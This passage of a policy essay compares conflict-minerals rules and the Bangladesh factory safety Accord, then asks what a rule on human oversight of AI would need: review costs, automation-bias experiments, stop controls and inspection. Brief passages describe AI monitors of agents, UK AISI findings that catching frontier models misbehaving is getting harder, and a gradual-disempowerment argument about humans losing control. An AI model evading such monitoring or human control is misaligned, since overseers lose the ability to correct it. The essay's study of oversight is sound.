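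The signatories, French Hill and Bill Huizenga, also argue that the rule drives American firms out of central Africa and leaves its minerals to China. The boycott evidence gives this some support. Hill and Huizenga point to a 2025 peace agreement between Congo and Rwanda as a possible reason to end the rule. But under Dodd-Frank the president may end it only once armed groups are no longer directly involved in the mineral trade and benefiting from it, and in September M23 still held Rubaya. A waiver or revision would be easier to justify, because the president would only have to find that it serves national security.

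### The European rule for importers

The European Union adopted its own rule, Regulation 2017/821, in 2017, and importers' duties began in January 2021. It requires firms that import the four metals or their ores into the EU to follow the OECD's guidance on responsible sourcing. It covers conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere in the world, so importers have less reason to switch from central Africa to suppliers in another conflict zone. National authorities check importers' compliance and can order them to fix problems.

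The EU rule covers importers, which are closer to the smelters that form the supply chain's chokepoint. A firm that imports tin into Rotterdam is likely to know which smelter it bought from, while a kettle company in Ohio has to trace its supply chain back to the smelter. The EU rule also goes beyond disclosure by drawing on OECD guidance, under which a buyer should stop buying from a supplier if it finds a reasonable risk that the supplier is supporting armed groups. An American company can satisfy the SEC by reporting that it investigated and couldn't determine whether its minerals financed armed groups.

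But the EU rule covers metals and ores, not the products made from them. If a factory in China puts smuggled tantalum into a phone, the firm that imports the phone into Germany has no duty under this regulation. The US rule also covers finished products, if a US-listed company makes them or has them made. Some companies fall under both rules. STMicroelectronics (2026), a European chipmaker with shares listed in New York, files one report for both.

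The EU rule is also vulnerable to false paperwork. *De Rubaya à Bruxelles, la filière opaque du coltan étiqueté «Rwanda»*, an article about Congolese coltan labeled as Rwandan, describes Amnesty International's challenge to the EU over the traceability of its minerals. There is less evidence about the effects of the EU rule than about those of the American one. GAO's data on violence end only two years after importers' duties began, so they can't show much about the EU rule's effect.

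### Disclosure without a penalty

The disclosure rule gives a company that cares about its reputation a reason not to investigate its suppliers too closely. Suppose two kettle companies buy tin from the same smelter. The first spends $500,000 on investigators, finds that some of the tin came from a militia's mine, and reports this. The second sends out a questionnaire, gets vague answers, and reports that it could not determine the origin. Both have obeyed the law, but only the first will get bad press.

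This may explain some of the 62% who could not determine their minerals' origin, but probably not most. About two thirds of companies in GAO's sample complained of complex supply chains or a lack of information about specific products, and a company several suppliers away from a smelter often can't get answers even if it wants them. Companies would have the same incentive under any disclosure rule that lets them answer "we don't know."

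Punishing companies that buy from militia mines, or banning products unless the seller can prove where the metals came from, would give the second company a reason to investigate, but it would also make the boycott worse. In the earlier example, the smelter left Congo to save $3 a kilogram, even though it faced no fine. If a false tag could also lead to a large fine, the smelter would have even less reason to buy from an honest Congolese mine.

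A cage-free law avoids this problem because a farmer in Iowa can rebuild the barn, invite an inspector and keep selling to California. A Congolese miner can't drive out a militia or pay for a tracing scheme alone. A penalty is more likely to help where suppliers can meet the standard and prove it at a cost that buyers will accept. In eastern Congo, someone would first have to pay for inspections and make the mines safe enough for inspectors to visit.

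## The Bangladesh factory safety accord

Bangladeshi garment factories, like Congolese mines, needed help paying for safety improvements. A factory that earns a few cents on each shirt will struggle to buy fire doors or reinforce its columns, and if it raises its prices to cover the work, brands can move their orders to a cheaper factory. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh addressed this through a contract between clothing brands and unions. A similar draft existed before the 2013 Rana Plaza collapse, but hardly any brands would sign it.

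### Private audits and an unsigned agreement

Brands had sent private auditors to their suppliers for years. The auditors mostly checked things like pay records, working hours and fire extinguishers, and they rarely published their reports. The brand or the factory paid for the audit, so an auditor who failed too many factories could lose work.

Auditors had visited two of the factories in Rana Plaza under the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme run by European retailers. Their checks did not cover the strength of the building, whose owner had added floors without proper permission. Cracks appeared on 23 April 2013, and an engineer warned that the building was unsafe. Managers ordered the garment workers back inside the next morning, and the building collapsed.

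Private auditing had also failed in Pakistan. In September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a textile factory in Karachi. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified the factory under SA8000, an international labor standard.

Unions and labor groups had already proposed an alternative, in which independent engineers would inspect the factories and brands would take on duties that unions could enforce. Two companies had signed by 2012: PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, and the German retailer Tchibo. But the agreement needed four brands to take effect, according to *Keep all workers safe* by Clean Clothes Campaign. The campaign, a network of labor groups, had helped lead the effort, so it is not a neutral source.

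A brand had good reason to wait for the others, because it had little leverage over a factory owner by itself. Suppose a factory makes six million shirts a year, split equally among ten brands, and earns a profit of $0.05 on each, or $300,000 in total. Engineers find that it needs $300,000 of repairs. A brand that demands the repairs alone threatens only $30,000 of the owner's yearly profit, so the lost orders would take ten years to cost the owner as much as the repairs. If all ten brands make the same demand, refusing costs the owner $300,000 in the first year.

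### Why brands signed within weeks

On 15 May 2013, three weeks after the collapse, 40 brands signed the Accord with eight Bangladeshi unions and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, according to UNI Global Union's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord*. IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on* (2026) gives the number of original signatories as 43. By July 2015 there were 220 signatories.

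The scale of the disaster mattered. People found brands' labels in the rubble, which made it hard for those companies to deny a connection. But earlier disasters had not been enough. Even after a fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory near Dhaka killed more than 110 workers in November 2012, the draft agreement did not get the two more signatures it needed.

The existing draft saved months of work after Rana Plaza, because the unions could negotiate from it immediately and sign on the workers' behalf. They set a deadline of 15 May, and campaigners pressed brands by name. Two days before the deadline, H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, announced that it would sign, and several other large European companies did the same.

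A comparison with Pakistan suggests how much this preparation helped. When the Ali Enterprises factory burned, unions and campaigners in Pakistan had no comparable draft that brands were close to adopting. A binding agreement for Pakistan took effect only in January 2023, more than ten years after the fire. But the Rana Plaza collapse killed over four times as many people and got far more attention abroad, so the draft doesn't fully explain the difference in speed.

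Johnston's rule about when companies give in to campaigns fits these events. After the collapse, a brand that refused to sign risked much worse publicity. Each new signature also made signing cheaper and more useful for the next brand, since more companies would share the cost of inspections and put pressure on the same factories. Campaigners can have a proposal ready before a disaster happens, which may matter for AI incidents too.

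Activists hoped that Gap and Walmart would also sign, but neither did. According to Common Dreams (2013), Garrett Brown, who coordinated a network of health and safety specialists, argued that the agreement's value depended on major companies joining together.

### What the contract requires

The Accord has changed since 2013, and a Bangladeshi organization now runs the inspections. The basic arrangement is the same:

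1. A brand gives the Accord's staff a list of the factories that make its clothes in the country and requires those factories to take part.
2. Independent engineers inspect each factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards, and now for unsafe boilers. The Accord publishes the findings and a repair plan with deadlines, so a union or a reporter can check whether a factory is late with its fire doors.
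3. The brand negotiates commercial terms that make it financially feasible for the factory to carry out the repairs. It might pay more per shirt, lend the factory money or pay for orders in advance.
4. A factory that makes too little progress receives warnings. If it still doesn't improve, every signatory must stop buying from it.
5. Workers can report hazards confidentially or anonymously, and can refuse work they reasonably think is unsafe.
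6. If a brand breaks its promises, the unions can take it to arbitration, a private process in which a tribunal makes a binding decision. A court in the brand's home country can enforce the result.

The third duty is unusual because a typical supplier code sets requirements and leaves the factory to pay for them. In the shirt example, an extra $0.01 a shirt from all ten brands would raise $60,000 a year, which would cover the $300,000 of repairs in five years. But the contract sets no price, so a brand could agree to the extra cent and then negotiate the same amount off its next order, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

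The fees are small compared with what the brands buy. The International Accord's *Information Pack for Brands and Retailers* (2026) lists maximum yearly fees of $100,000 for the central office, $250,000 for Bangladesh and $203,500 for Pakistan. Even if all 300 current signatories paid all three maximums, the total would be about $166 million, or 0.6% of the $26 billion of goods they buy from the two countries each year. Most pay much less, but their fees don't cover the repairs.

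An engineer inspecting a factory under the accord can see that a stairwell exit is locked, whereas smelter audits depend on paperwork from somewhere else.

### The two arbitration cases

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two brands before the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers complete repairs on time and of failing to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. The tribunal kept the brands' names secret. It ruled in September 2017 that the cases could go ahead, and both brands then settled, one that December and the other in January 2018.

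The second brand agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. The $2 million comes to at most about $13,000 a factory, enough for some fire doors but not for rebuilding a weak structure. The terms of the first settlement stayed confidential. Eastern Eye's *Retailers, unions agree to extend Bangladesh workers safety accord by 3 months* reports that UNI's deputy head, Alke Boessiger, said two retailers were taken to court and forced to pay large sums. In fact, the unions used arbitration, and the payments came from settlements.

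These cases show that the contract was enforceable. Kroger and Walmart fell behind on their cage-free pledges without facing such a claim, because advocacy groups had no contract to enforce. Unions have since negotiated contracts on AI in some workplaces, and they can enforce those too.

But because the cases settled, the tribunal never decided how much a brand must pay before repairs count as "financially feasible", a duty the contract leaves vague. A union that brings the next case will have no ruling on it to cite.

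### The Alliance, a rival without unions

Eastern Eye reports that North American retailers including Walmart, Target and Macy's did not want to sign a deal that could lead to lawsuits at home. In July 2013 they launched a separate scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which Gap also joined.

| | The 2013 Accord | The Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Brands and unions | Mostly North American retailers and brands |
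| Who could act against a member that broke its promises | Unions, through arbitration and the courts | Other members, without the courts |
| What a factory risked by refusing repairs | Orders from all signatories | Orders from all members |
| Length | Five years, with successor agreements in 2018, 2021 and 2023 | Five years, until the end of 2018 |

The Alliance also inspected factories, trained workers and ran a telephone helpline. By its own final count in 2018, its factories had finished 93% of the required repairs, and 428 factories had completed their main repair plans. But many factories made clothes for members of both schemes, so some of those repairs would have happened under the Accord anyway.

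If the Alliance's count is roughly right, most repairs could happen without brands having to face the courts. Under either scheme, a factory owner who refused to install fire doors stood to lose many customers at once. The Accord may still have made the Alliance stricter, because campaigners could easily have criticized the Alliance if its results were weaker.

Enforceable duties probably mattered more once public attention faded. The Alliance closed after five years, and some of its members moved to a smaller successor called Nirapon. The Accord's unions pressed for a new agreement each time one expired. During the renewal talks in 2021, Eastern Eye's sources said the brands' association wanted a deal that North American retailers would also sign. Weaker enforcement might have attracted them, but it would have removed the main difference between the two schemes.

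### What inspectors found and factories fixed

Factories have corrected about 140,000 of the 170,000 hazards that engineers found, or 82%, according to an older summary by the International Accord, which now oversees the agreements. IndustriALL reported a similar figure, 81%, in April 2026. Workers and managers unlocked exits, installed alarms and sprinklers, replaced faulty wiring and strengthened buildings. Some factories had to evacuate until engineers declared them safe.

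The 81% is a share of hazards, not factories. The older total covers about 2,400 factories, which had an average of about 71 hazards each and still have about 12. A missing exit sign counts the same as an overloaded column, and the remaining repairs may include many of the most expensive ones. The rate also can't be compared directly with the Alliance's 93%, because the Accord keeps adding factories and has started to inspect boilers.

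*Binding Power* (Anner 2018) found large gains in building safety after the Rana Plaza collapse and attributed them to the Accord's binding commitments. The repair records are stronger evidence for this than the timing of most cage-free pledges is for claims about hens, because they list the hazards at each factory and show when engineers confirmed the repairs. Some owners would have made repairs anyway after the collapse, but brands and auditors had worried about fires in Bangladesh for years without anything close to 140,000 repairs being made.

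Fewer hazards should mean fewer deaths, and Clean Clothes Campaign says that deaths and injuries fell drastically. It is hard to estimate how much of the fall came from the Accord, because a few disasters account for most of the deaths in the worst years. A collapse on the scale of Rana Plaza is so rare that deaths would almost certainly have fallen after 2013 even without repairs. Comparing factories under the Accord with all the others would not be fair either, because exporters that supply large brands may have had better buildings to begin with.

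Inspectors can also miss hazards the agreement doesn't cover. In 2017 a boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory and killed 13 people. The factory had finished nearly all the repairs the Accord required, including fire separation around the boiler room, according to IndustriALL's *Statement on the fatal explosion at Multifabs Limited garment factory in Bangladesh*. But the Accord left boilers to the government, whose inspection department had far too few staff.

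The Accord tried out boiler inspections in 2018. Clean Clothes Campaign blames factory owners for slowing the introduction of these inspections, and says there were not enough inspectors to work faster until 2024. Boilers remain dangerous, and on 3 December 2026 *12 sustain burns in boiler explosion at Gazipur garment factory* (2026) reported another accident, although it is unclear whether the Accord covered that factory.

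### A randomized test of safety committees

The best experimental evidence comes from the Alliance. Since 2013, Bangladeshi law has required factories with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee of managers and workers. Many factories ignored the law or had committees that did very little. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Laura Boudreau worked with 29 of the Alliance's buyers to test what happened when buyers enforced the law.

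Boudreau randomly chose half of the 84 factories in the experiment for stricter enforcement, in which buyers required each factory to set up a proper committee and checked its progress. The other half served as a comparison group. Boudreau followed both groups for nearly a year.

The factories that the buyers targeted improved their compliance with the committee law. The stronger committees also slightly improved objective measures of safety. Boudreau found no sign that the improvements reduced wages, employment or productivity, which weakens the common objection that safety rules lead to job losses.

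The gains came mostly in well-managed factories. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. An owner threatened with lost orders can buy a fire door, but a committee works only if managers hold meetings, listen to workers and act on what they hear. In a badly run factory, buyers' demands may just add paperwork and raise expectations that managers don't meet.

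The experiment is a narrower test than a comparison between factories with and without a safety agreement. All 84 factories supplied Alliance members and had already faced inspections, which may have left less room for improvement. With so few factories, it could also have missed moderate effects on wages or productivity.

### Prices, wages and contracts

Factory buildings became safer after Rana Plaza, but Anner found that the prices brands paid Bangladeshi suppliers fell by about 13%. Cheaper cotton may explain part of the drop, but there is little reason to think that brands negotiated generously to make repairs affordable. A factory that receives lower prices and has a large repair bill has to save money elsewhere, and wages are one of the few costs it controls.

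*The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) uses national labor surveys to compare how conditions changed for garment workers and for workers in other industries after the collapse. Garment workers' conditions improved by comparison. Later, however, women's wages fell relative to those of the comparison group, and written contracts became less common.

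These results can't separate the Accord's effect from those of other changes during the same period. In December 2013 the government raised the minimum monthly wage for garment workers from 3,000 to 5,300 taka, which would have pushed wages up until inflation eroded the increase. Brands also became more reluctant to use small subcontractors, and the Alliance was inspecting factories too. The later fall in wages could reflect repair costs, lower prices, the fading effect of the minimum wage increase or some combination of these.

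There is reason to judge the Accord by workers' incomes as well as building safety. A woman who sews shirts in a safer factory may be less likely to die in a fire but earn less than she would have otherwise. The original agreement protected workers' income when a factory closed for repairs but had no other rule on wages, so a brand could comply while paying factories prices that kept wages low.

### Brands and factories outside the agreement

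In September 2026, the International Accord announced that 300 brands had signed its agreement, the most for any version. They buy from over 2,000 factories with more than 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* lists the earlier versions.

| Agreement | Countries with inspections | Brands |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Bangladesh | 40 at first, 220 by July 2015 |
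| 2018 | Bangladesh | More than 190 |
| 2021 | Bangladesh, then Pakistan from 2023 | More than 175 in the first year |
| 2023 | Bangladesh and Pakistan | 300 by September 2026 |

Not all 300 have duties in Bangladesh, since a brand has to sign up for only one of the two countries.

Several large companies have refused to sign. Just Style's *Levi Strauss, Gap, Walmart, Amazon urged to sign garment factory safety accord* reported that IndustriALL criticized these four companies when the agreement had 194 signatories. According to Just Style, Clean Clothes Campaign has also criticized IKEA and the sports retailer Decathlon for staying out of the 2023 agreement and relying on audits the group considers less rigorous.

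A company that doesn't sign the accord can still benefit from the repairs. If nine of the ten brands in the shirt example sign and the factory installs sprinklers, the tenth brand's shirts are made in the same safer building. Just Style reported that Clean Clothes Campaign accused Levi Strauss and IKEA of this kind of free riding. Free riding may also keep shoppers from buying cage-free eggs, but a binding agreement reduces the problem more effectively because a few hundred brands are easier to persuade than millions of shoppers, and campaigners can name each brand that refuses.

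The renewal in Pakistan shows that brands can also leave. More than 100 of the 143 brands that signed the first Pakistan agreement had signed the new one by early 2026, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *At a decisive moment, some brands seem to deprioritise worker safety*. IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026) reports that four brands, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, did not intend to sign. LPP has more than 100 suppliers in Pakistan. The contract binds only the brands that sign it, so the unions can't take a brand to arbitration for leaving when the contract's term ends.

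The Accord also leaves out much of the supply chain of the brands that sign it. In Bangladesh it automatically covers factories that cut and sew clothes, but it covers a spinning mill or dye works only if it shares a building or compound with one of those factories. In February 2024 a gas pipe explosion at the Crony Group injured 14 workers. Clean Clothes Campaign says the group's clothing factory was under the Accord, but its textile unit across the street was not. The campaign recorded around 50 incidents at mills, warehouses and similar sites in Bangladesh from 2021 to 2025.

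### The explosion in Ashulia

On 20 September 2026 an explosion and fire killed at least nine people at Pretty Composite Textiles in Ashulia, near Dhaka. An early report, *Gas cylinder blast at Ashulia garment factory kills 6* (2026), quotes a fire official saying that a cylinder exploded while people were unloading a van. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026) gives a different preliminary account: a spark from an electric supply line near the edge of the site may have ignited gas. The fire then spread to an area where gas-powered vehicles were parked.

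The Ashulia factory was probably under the Accord, although the International Accord has not said so directly. Engineers from the Bangladeshi inspection body examined the site after the accident, and investigators spoke to members of the factory's safety committee. Clean Clothes Campaign says that factories outside the Accord do not receive such inspections after an accident. When a fire killed at least 16 people at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, Dhaka, in October 2025, the International Accord said that, to its knowledge, no signatory had listed either site, but it made no such statement about Ashulia.

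The two accidents suggest different problems. In Mirpur the victims died because exits were locked, a hazard the Accord's inspectors routinely look for, so the obvious remedy would be to cover more factories. If Ashulia was covered, inspectors either missed a danger around the factory's gas supply or did not get it fixed in time. Investigators would have to establish the cause to know which.

### Factory owners and the next agreement

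Since June 2020, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, or RSC, has run the inspections in Bangladesh. Brands, unions and factory owners share control of the RSC, whereas owners had no such role in the original Accord. The change gave the program local support after owners had challenged it in court, but it also gave owners a say in how strictly to enforce repairs at their own factories.

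A dispute over worker complaints shows the difficulty. Workers had filed over 4,000 health and safety complaints by November 2025, and some had received maternity pay, compensation for injuries or their jobs back as a result. The complaint system had to turn away many complaints about unpaid wages and similar matters. In October 2025 the RSC's board agreed to accept these as well, starting with about 1,000 factories. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, the owners' organizations supported the change at the meeting and then claimed nobody had consulted them. By February 2026 the expansion was on hold, and the RSC planned to restart it with only selected factories and brands.

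The agreement for Bangladesh expires on 31 December 2026 unless brands and unions renew it. The wider international agreement renews automatically for three years unless one side gives notice 90 days before it expires. In April 2026 brands and unions were preparing to negotiate on Bangladesh, and hundreds of factories still had unfinished repairs. IndustriALL wants the next agreement to cover more workplaces and more kinds of complaints, and to change how the RSC is run. The RSC could keep inspecting factories without a new agreement, but unions would lose their contractual right to make brands pay for the program, ensure that factories can afford repairs, and stop buying from factories that refuse to make repairs.

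## What a rule on human oversight of AI would have to specify

An inspector has no simple way to confirm that a person oversees an AI system, because a reviewer who approves every decision without reading it can leave much the same log as a careful reviewer.

This can happen even with qualified reviewers, as it did in a Los Angeles court. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court attorneys are supposed to check the request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that the attorneys have about four minutes for each case, and the documents average 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests, all of which the court had granted, the researchers found six with defects that should have ruled out a judgment, a category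 that includes debts too old to sue over.

The attorneys were checking creditors' filings, not AI output. But the court would have complied with any rule that required only a qualified person with the power to say no.

### Approving, sampling and stopping

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for the overseer. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results. A rule would have to turn these positions into tasks that a company can staff, mainly approving every decision, reviewing a sample, and stopping the system. These tasks differ greatly in cost.

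A health insurer's AI system might decide 10,000 claims a day. Having a person approve every decision, at three minutes each, would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 reviewers working eight-hour days. Reviewing a random 5% would take 25 hours, or about three reviewers. The table assumes that the system gets 2% of claims wrong, that reviewers notice 70% of the wrong decisions they look at, and that they earn $30 an hour.

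| Per day | Approve every claim | Review a random 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 63 | 3 |
| Cost | $15,000 | $750 |
| Wrong decisions that a reviewer sees | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 140 | 7 |
| Wrong decisions that stand | 60 | 193 |

Checking the sample helps very few of that day's patients, but it measures how well the system works. If the error rate jumped from 2% to 6%, the reviewers would find about 21 wrong decisions a day instead of 7, an increase someone should notice. A rarer fault is easier to miss. If the system wrongly rejects 20 people a day who all have the same unusual disease, the sample will include none of them on 36% of days. On most other days it will include one or two, which look like isolated mistakes.

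The power to stop the system costs the insurer little until someone uses it. Before anyone can use it, someone has to notice a problem, usually through one of the other two tasks. The insurer also needs another way to process claims. If it has laid off the people who used to process them by hand, it can't pay anyone while the system is stopped, so a manager will hesitate to stop it.

A rule can combine the three. A wrongly denied claim usually hurts a patient more than a wrongly paid one hurts the insurer, so the rule could require a person to approve every denial and let the insurer check only a sample of the rest. If the system denies 1,000 claims a day, reviewing those takes about six people instead of 63. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, since a payment can't be recalled if someone reviews it days after an agent sent it.

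Companies will want to drop reviews once a system has a good record. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a rule of thumb that a company needs roughly 3/*q* audits of a given kind of task, all without error, to show that the error rate is below *q*. That means 300 clean audits for an error rate below 1%, and 3,000 for one below 0.1%. Even the lower rate would allow up to 10 wrong claims a day at the insurer. The calculation also assumes that the auditors would have recognized an error.

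### Competition and gradual disempowerment

Three minutes of review at $30 an hour adds $1.50 to the cost of a claim, so an insurer that skips the review can charge less.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of pressure could eventually cause people to lose their influence over society, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. In the paper's account, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human work. Companies need employees, who can quit or strike, and states need taxpayers. As AI takes over the work, people lose that leverage. Firms that insist on strict oversight fall behind firms that hand decisions to AI, and the winners can use their money to influence the laws that might have restrained them. According to the paper, the result could be irreversible and could even end in human extinction.

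*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay in reply, disputes much of this. It argues that people would still own the companies and the computers, so they would receive the income from AI labor, and governments could tax it. Power might end up with a small elite, but humans would still hold it. The essay also doubts that the few people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete until they lost control themselves if truthful AI advisers were warning them. On this view, the convincing versions of the argument come down to two familiar dangers, AI systems with the wrong goals and too much power held by too few people. The essay adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

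The point about ownership is a fair objection to the most extreme conclusion, but it does little for a patient, because an insurer's shareholders can stay rich while nobody at the company can correct a wrong denial. People can also respond in time only if they are still measuring what the systems do and can still switch them off. The last objection is the strongest one against making people approve every decision forever. It is weaker against having people sample decisions and be able to stop the system, because an insurer would learn through sampling that a system deserves more freedom.

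If insurers drop human review because of competition, a rule that binds every insurer in a market removes the advantage of skipping it, much as a sales ban stops caged eggs from undercutting cage-free ones. Such a rule would not solve the problem of scale, though. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do so much work, so quickly, that close human oversight may fail even where companies attempt it.

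### Who could oversee what

The insurer's reviewers are at the end of a long chain, and other people could catch some problems before a claim ever reaches them.

| Stage | Who could oversee it | What they could do | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data work | People who label or check training data, and their supervisors | Correct bad examples before a model learns from them | A sample of labels that independent experts check again |
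| Model training | The developer's researchers and managers | Pause or end a training run | Who may halt a run, and records of past halts |
| Testing | The developer's testers and outside evaluators | Advise against a release, or block it | Whether a bad result has ever delayed a release |
| Application | The company that turns the model into a product | Decide which actions need approval, and build a way to stop them | The product itself, by trying the controls |
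| Use | The deployer's staff | Approve, sample, reverse or stop decisions | Logs, time per case and tests with known errors |

Chipmaking is the most concentrated stage of the AI supply chain, but a chipmaker can't see how an AI system handles an insurance claim. Relatively few companies train the most capable models, so a rule about training and testing could reach many products through them, though it couldn't control how each customer uses those products.

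Regulating the application stage may be a useful compromise, because one software company can sell the same claims system to dozens of insurers. If the law required that company to build in a working stop control and a log of each review, every customer would get both. An insurer could still tell its staff never to use them, so a rule for developers can't replace one for deployers.

Deployers also have to choose suitable overseers. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. The insurer could use both. A nurse would recognize an implausible diagnosis, while a specialist in AI failures might notice that the system keeps rejecting claims for the same disease.

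The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, divides the oversight of advanced AI into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, May 2026). In December, the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that oversight is getting harder. Many of the properties that make it possible to catch frontier models misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

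An agent can take far more steps than a person can read, so companies now commonly have a second AI model review the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The human overseer depends on what that second model flags. A rule written for today's models could therefore become obsolete even if everyone follows it, which is a good reason to make companies repeat their oversight tests whenever they change models.

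### Whether reviewers catch errors

Reviewers are much better at catching some errors than others. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The participants believed that an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted the mistakes. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

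Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the one they were shown. They let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants. A chance of a bonus made no difference, but the bonus was only £0.75 and went only to the top 10%. People who were skeptical of AI did better than people who liked it.

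Training does not reliably prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT-4o, an older model. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. Those who received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

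An older mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. The researchers first gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions from a supposed AI product to build their trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

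Other studies are more encouraging. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant for the Los Angeles court and tested it with 66 law students, randomly assigned to work with or without it. For each legal requirement, the assistant gave a recommendation and quoted the passages it relied on, with links to the original documents. Students who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster, and they caught most of its mistakes. They had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes for each case, compared with four minutes at the court.

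*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. They usually spotted the fabrications, and doctors working with the model made fewer errors overall. But the doctors counted the fabrications themselves, so the 6.5% excludes any they missed.

People may also resist bad advice better if they form their own view first. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification themselves, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. One group switched to follow wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. The experiment didn't test whether answering first kept these rates low, but a rule could require it for decisions important enough to justify the extra time.

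Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 70th percentile. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between experiments. AI agents did most of the finding and reading of papers, with only small checks by people.

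If a system already makes better decisions than its reviewers, requiring them to approve each one could make the average decision worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, though this was only a correlation. Oversight also has purposes besides improving average performance. An insurer might accept slightly more ordinary mistakes in return for a much lower chance that one fault harms thousands of patients before anyone stops it.

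These experiments probably overstate how many errors people catch at work. In the physicians' trial, half of the cases contained planted errors for the group given bad advice, and 12 of the 40 later mammograms contained them too. At the insurer, only one claim in fifty is wrong, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. But a doctor responsible for a real patient may take more care than a participant with a written case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the screen design and how far people are held accountable.

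### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and finds that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. Because the policies are written as if they can, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the reviewer as the safeguard.

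The reviewer may then take the blame. Green discusses a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a mistaken facial recognition match. If an officer was supposed to check the match, the police department and the software company can blame the arrest on that officer's carelessness, and nobody has to ask whether the department should have bought the software.

More recent policies have the same problem. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government. In comments on Google's spam protection for Gmail, Green pointed out that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to get through (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

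The newer experiments partly counter this, because the law students and cardiologists caught most of the AI's mistakes. People can therefore do the job under some conditions. A defender of oversight could add that if the reviewer were removed, an agency determined to use the algorithm might do so with no one checking it.

Neither reply answers the complaint about false security. The law students had training, time and links to the evidence, but an agency can usually satisfy an oversight rule without giving its reviewers any of these. Having a reviewer then reassures the public, much as a safety certificate reassured buyers about the Ali Enterprises factory weeks before it burned. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval through a public process before adopting the algorithm. A rule that required proof that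 oversight works would answer much of the complaint, if companies couldn't easily fake the proof.

### What an inspector could measure

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether stepping in has any effect. An inspector can partly test each of these, though a company can game every measure.

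**Authority to stop.** An inspector could arrive unannounced, ask the person on duty to halt the system, and time how long it takes. A company can pass this drill and still discourage staff from halting the system. It might set a quota of 300 claims a day, which leaves 1.6 minutes for each, and give poor reviews to people who fall behind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore also requires that overriding the system not harm a reviewer's career. To check this, the inspector would need personnel records and private interviews with the reviewers who overrule the system most.

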